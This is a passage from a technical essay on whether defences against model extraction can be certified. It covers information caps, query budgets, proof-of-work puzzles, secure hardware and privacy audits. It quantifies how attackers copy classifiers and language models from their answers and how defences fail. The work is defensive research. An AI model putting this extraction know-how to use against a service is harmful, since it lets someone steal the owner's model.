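The cap cannot be lower than the agreement an attacker can reach with this side information alone. If training on 5,000 photographs gives a model with 85% accuracy, that model agrees with the target at least 80% of the time without any queries. Queries can then add at most five percentage points before the copy exceeds the cap.

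A relative guarantee would limit how much queries help an attacker, for example to a gain of at most five points in fidelity, whatever the attacker already knows. Differential privacy has roughly this form, since it limits what one person's record adds to an attacker's knowledge. In extraction, outside knowledge can make the answers more useful, so the guarantee would have to hold for the attacker whose knowledge makes them most useful. With the secret constant shift described earlier, for example, a few outside labels were enough to largely correct all the answers.

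### A budget that covers every account

The company can be certain only of the total number of answers it has given to everyone, because fake accounts, resellers and sales of transcripts can hide who ends up with them. If it handles a million photographs a day, a budget of 200,000 answers runs out in under five hours. To rely on a smaller total for each attacker, the company must know its customers and trust them not to pool their answers.

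A certified defence cannot rely on query monitoring to close this gap, because *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) uses cryptographic learning theory to show that monitoring has limits as a defence against extraction.

Another approach makes queries require more computation from the customer instead of limiting their number. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The computer has to find a string that begins with a certain number of zeros after a standard function scrambles it. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts. The owner sets the difficulty using a group of models trained on separate parts of its data. The more these models disagree about an account's queries, compared with an ordinary customer's,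 the harder the puzzles become.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The ordinary customer sends randomly chosen images of the kind the target was built for, and that row gives the fidelity of a copy trained on the target's answers.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 66.0% |
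| Attacker with similar images, using MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 92.2% |
| Attacker with images from another collection | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88.7% |
| Attacker with synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 88.0% |

The puzzles slow down attackers who send unusual images, but the attacker who sent ordinary ones made the most faithful copy. That attacker's time rose by 24%, compared with 23% for the customer. Proof of work doesn't change the answers, so it doesn't limit fidelity at any given number of queries. Splitting queries between accounts may make the puzzles easier, because the difficulty depends on each account's running total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query to prevent this, but leave it to future work.

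### An information cap in numbers

A cap on the information in each answer would give a proof that holds regardless of the attacker's computing power. Kaneko and Baldwin define the leak per query as the mutual information between the answer and whatever the attacker wants to learn. For a certificate against model extraction, the attacker's target would be the model's behaviour.

Suppose a language model's answers carry at most 500 bits each. This is a generous assumption for the owner, because 32 freely chosen tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can already carry that much. An attacker who collects 16 million answers, about as many as Anthropic reported in February, receives up to

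500 × 16,000,000 = 8,000,000,000 bits,

or one gigabyte. By the counting bound, a certificate with δ = 1% would require the owner to show that no single copy is good enough for more than about one in 2^8,000,000,007 of the models the target might have been.

Eight billion bits may be enough to copy a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, which takes 112 billion bits to write down, because the copy doesn't need the same weights and the attacker can start from a public model. Suppose that changing 10 million numbers in the public model, at 16 bits each, would make it behave enough like the target. Those changes amount to 160 million bits. 320,000 answers could carry that many, and 16 million answers could carry 50 times as many. This doesn't prove that an attacker could work out the changes from the answers, but the cap doesn't rule it out.

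To keep 16 million answers below 160 million bits, the owner would have to lower the cap to 10 bits per answer. The service could then choose each reply from only 1,024 possibilities, which is fewer than the number of options it has for a single token.

Classifiers that return only a label already meet such a cap. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so the 8,000 labels in the MixMatch attack carried at most about 27,000 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes. Those labels, together with unlabelled images, were enough to train a copy with 92.2% fidelity.

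A proof must also limit what answers reveal about the model, which is the secret an extraction attacker wants. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies how little an answer reveals about the customer's input. The service adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If the label provably stays the same for all inputs within some distance, an observer who sees it has almost no advantage in telling those inputs apart. With enough noise, the success rate of a face-reconstruction attack fell from 73% to 4%. But the defence is not designed to stop copying, and an attacker can still learn the model's overall behaviour from many labels. In the paper's extraction experiment, more noise made both the copy and the service less accurate.

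### Why useful answers are training data

An answer is useful to a customer if it tells them something they could not easily have worked out. The question and answer together also show how to do the task. Allouah and colleagues point out that an attacker can build a training set from anything that reveals a model's abilities, including its corrections of errors, its feedback on proposed solutions and the order in which it uses tools.

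The weld certificate has this problem. The model is 95% accurate and the defence changes at most 2% of its labels, so at least 93% of the labels customers receive are correct. An attacker who sends 200,000 typical photographs gets at least about 186,000 correct labels. The company would have to prove that nobody can use them to train a model with more than 85% fidelity, which is hard to believe when 5,000 labelled photographs were enough for 80%. A plausible certificate would need a budget closer to a few thousand answers, which the service would use up in minutes.

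Jin and colleagues found the same connection between usefulness and copying. When their service returned the majority label from 100 noisy versions of each input instead of 10, customers got more accurate labels, and attackers generally got more accurate copies of the model.

It is easier to prove that a defence preserves a model's usefulness than that it prevents copying. *ADS-C* (2026), a version of antidistillation sampling for classifiers, guarantees that the top label never changes. Its effect on copying was only measured, with the copy's fidelity on CIFAR-10 falling from 83% to 52%. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee helps an attacker who knows the defence, because they can trust every top label. As with ModelGuard, the attacker could train on the labels alone, so 52% is not an upper bound on fidelity.

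### An assumption about a trained model

If the answers contain enough information to build a good copy, a certificate has to show that finding one would take too much computation. The existing hardness theorems apply to networks built around a secret, such as a cryptographic key. For the weld classifier, the company might assume that no program can reach 85% fidelity from 200,000 labels in fewer than 2^80 steps, but that is almost exactly what the certificate is supposed to prove.

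Cryptographers trust their assumptions because many people have spent decades attacking the same public problems. Few outsiders will attack one company's weld classifier, and an open contest would release the model's answers, which the company wants to limit. A more convincing assumption would cover a broad family of trained models that anyone could study, with a proof linking the assumption to the fidelity of copies. Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing theory could not yet quantify the limits of extraction under different constraints.

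An alternative is to restrict the attackers by the weights their copies end up with. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, do this for a related problem, in which an owner publishes images but wants to prevent others from training useful models on them. The owner first alters the images slightly, so that models trained on them do badly on ordinary images. The certificate then takes three steps:

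1. The owner trains a stand-in model on the altered images.
2. The owner adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stand-in's weights many times and measures the accuracy of each noisy version.
3. To cap accuracy with probability q for noisy models centred up to a distance η from the stand-in, the owner takes the accuracy at the quantile Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

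If q is 90% and η equals σ, the quantile is 98.9%. The cap is then the accuracy that 98.9% of the noisy versions do not exceed, with a small allowance for sampling error.

This certificate limits the accuracy of the resulting model, which is what a thief cares about, and assumes nothing about the training algorithm. But it applies only to models whose weights resemble a random draw from around the stand-in's. A real attacker picks weights because they work well, and may use a different architecture. Wang, Xue and colleagues also show that a much better model can lie close to a bad one. They started with a classifier that had been trained on images altered by an earlier method and was about 10% accurate. Further training on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 images raised its accuracy to nearly 80% while changing the weights only slightly.

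### Secure hardware and encrypted inference

Secure hardware runs a model in an isolated part of a chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot easily read the weights. With encrypted inference, the service computes on an encrypted input and returns an answer that only the customer can decrypt. Some versions also hide the weights from customers whose computers do part of the calculation.

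Encrypted inference and secure hardware can help prevent theft of the model file, but the customer still receives the model's answers, which are all an extraction attack needs. Encrypted inference may even help attackers, because a provider that cannot read the queries cannot screen them. Secure hardware would be more useful to an auditor, since it can produce a signed record of which program it is running.

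### How certified robustness combines proofs and attacks

Research on small input changes already compares proofs with attacks using the same measure, robust accuracy. This is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change, such as altering every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A program called a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to an image causes a wrong label, while an attack searches for one that does. The share of images with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the share still labelled correctly after the attack is an upper bound.

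In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for which the two bounds almost meet. The verifier proved robustness for 35.84% of test images, and 36.69% survived the attack, so only 0.85% remained undecided. The classifier learned partly from another network that was trained only to resist attacks. For that network, 41.99% of images survived, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second time limit. Some of the 41.99% may be robust even though the verifier cannot prove it, and a better attack might succeed on others.

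Melis and colleagues closed the gap by training the classifier to be easy to verify. During training, they calculated the range of values each layer could produce over all permitted changes and penalised the classifier if the final range allowed a wrong label. This made the classifier much less accurate on unaltered images, at 53.69% compared with 73.55% for the other network.

An owner could likewise choose a target model that is easy to prove things about, and accept some loss of accuracy. It would also help if extraction proofs and attacks measured the same quantity. At present, proofs often limit information or errors in scores, while tests measure the copy's accuracy. The verifier's method does not carry over directly, because it encloses all permitted changes to an image in a simple range of numbers, and nobody knows a comparable way to enclose every program an attacker might use to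 train a copy.

A robustness certificate also applies only to one trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed can change certified robustness substantially. For networks that detect frost on Mars, the standard deviation across seeds was larger than all but one of the improvements recorded from 11 papers. The owner of a target model should therefore expect to repeat any calculation that depends on the model's weights after each update.

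### Testing a proof by attack

In machine learning, differential privacy usually limits how much a trained model reveals about whether any one record was in its training data. Smaller values of its parameter ε mean less leakage. If an attacker guesses whether a certain record was in the training data, the rate of correct "yes" guesses can be at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus a tiny allowance. An attack that exceeds this limit proves that the claimed ε is too low.

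Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested a training method with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled digit. Their attack wrongly reported the extra digit in 0.174% of the first group and correctly reported it in 4.922% of the second. If ε had been 0.21, the rate of correct reports could have been at most about 0.22%. They concluded with near certainty that the true ε was above 2.79. A programming error had made the protective noise too small by a factor of the batch size, 4,096. They estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

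Errors like this are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. Their tool runs a program with the same random choices on two datasets that differ in one record, then looks for differences where the proof allows none. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider show, without revealing the data, that it ran a stated program. Such a proof cannot establish that the program's privacy guarantee is valid. For extraction, it could show that a service runs the promised defence, but not that attackers have only 5,000 labelled photographs.

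Auditors can make statistical mistakes too. A privacy attack gives each model a score and guesses "yes" if the score is above a threshold. Many auditors try several thresholds on the same data and report the best result as if they had chosen that threshold in advance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier audits and found that this practice made the estimated leak exceed the proved limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allowed. Valid methods gave estimates 5% to 93% lower. One remedy is to choose the threshold on part of the data and measure the leak on the rest. An auditor of an extraction defence could similarly choose the best attack on some runs and measure its success on new ones.

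Differential privacy is harder to transfer to model extraction. It can hide one person's record because a useful model rarely depends on any single record, so its answers can stay almost the same when that record is removed. To hide a whole model, the service would have to give almost the same answers whichever model it was running, so customers would gain little from paying for a better one.

The proof behind a certified defence would also have to cover everything the model's interface returns. Libon and colleagues warn that changing one component can defeat a defence, and providers do change components. Many, for instance, have restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction. The proof should also hold against attackers who know how the defence works, since it may not stay secret. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the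 service inserts made-up tool descriptions into some sessions. Libon and colleagues identify this as a defence against distillation.

Suppose the auditor then makes 20 runs of an attack that meets all the certificate's conditions, with fresh randomness each time, and three of them beat the 85% cap. If the certificate were true and allowed a 1% chance of success in each run, three or more successes would happen about once in 1,000 audits. This calculation assumes the certificate covers the company's particular model. If the 1% instead includes the chance of drawing an easily copied model, repeated success against one model would not refute the theorem, though it would show that the company's own model is unprotected.

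If all 20 runs failed, the auditor would learn much less, because at 95% confidence the same attack could still succeed up to 14% of the time, and a better attack might always succeed. Privacy audits have had this problem. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026) examined two methods for generating synthetic data at a strict privacy setting. Earlier audits had estimated a leak of zero, but with a better attack the measured leak came close to the proved limit. For more complex methods, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), audits still tend to measure leaks well below the proved limit, so they can miss serious errors. How an auditor analyses the results can also matter. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), one analysis detected a violation when the claimed ε was 1.27 and the true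 value was 1.57, while another missed the violation even when the true value was 2.17.
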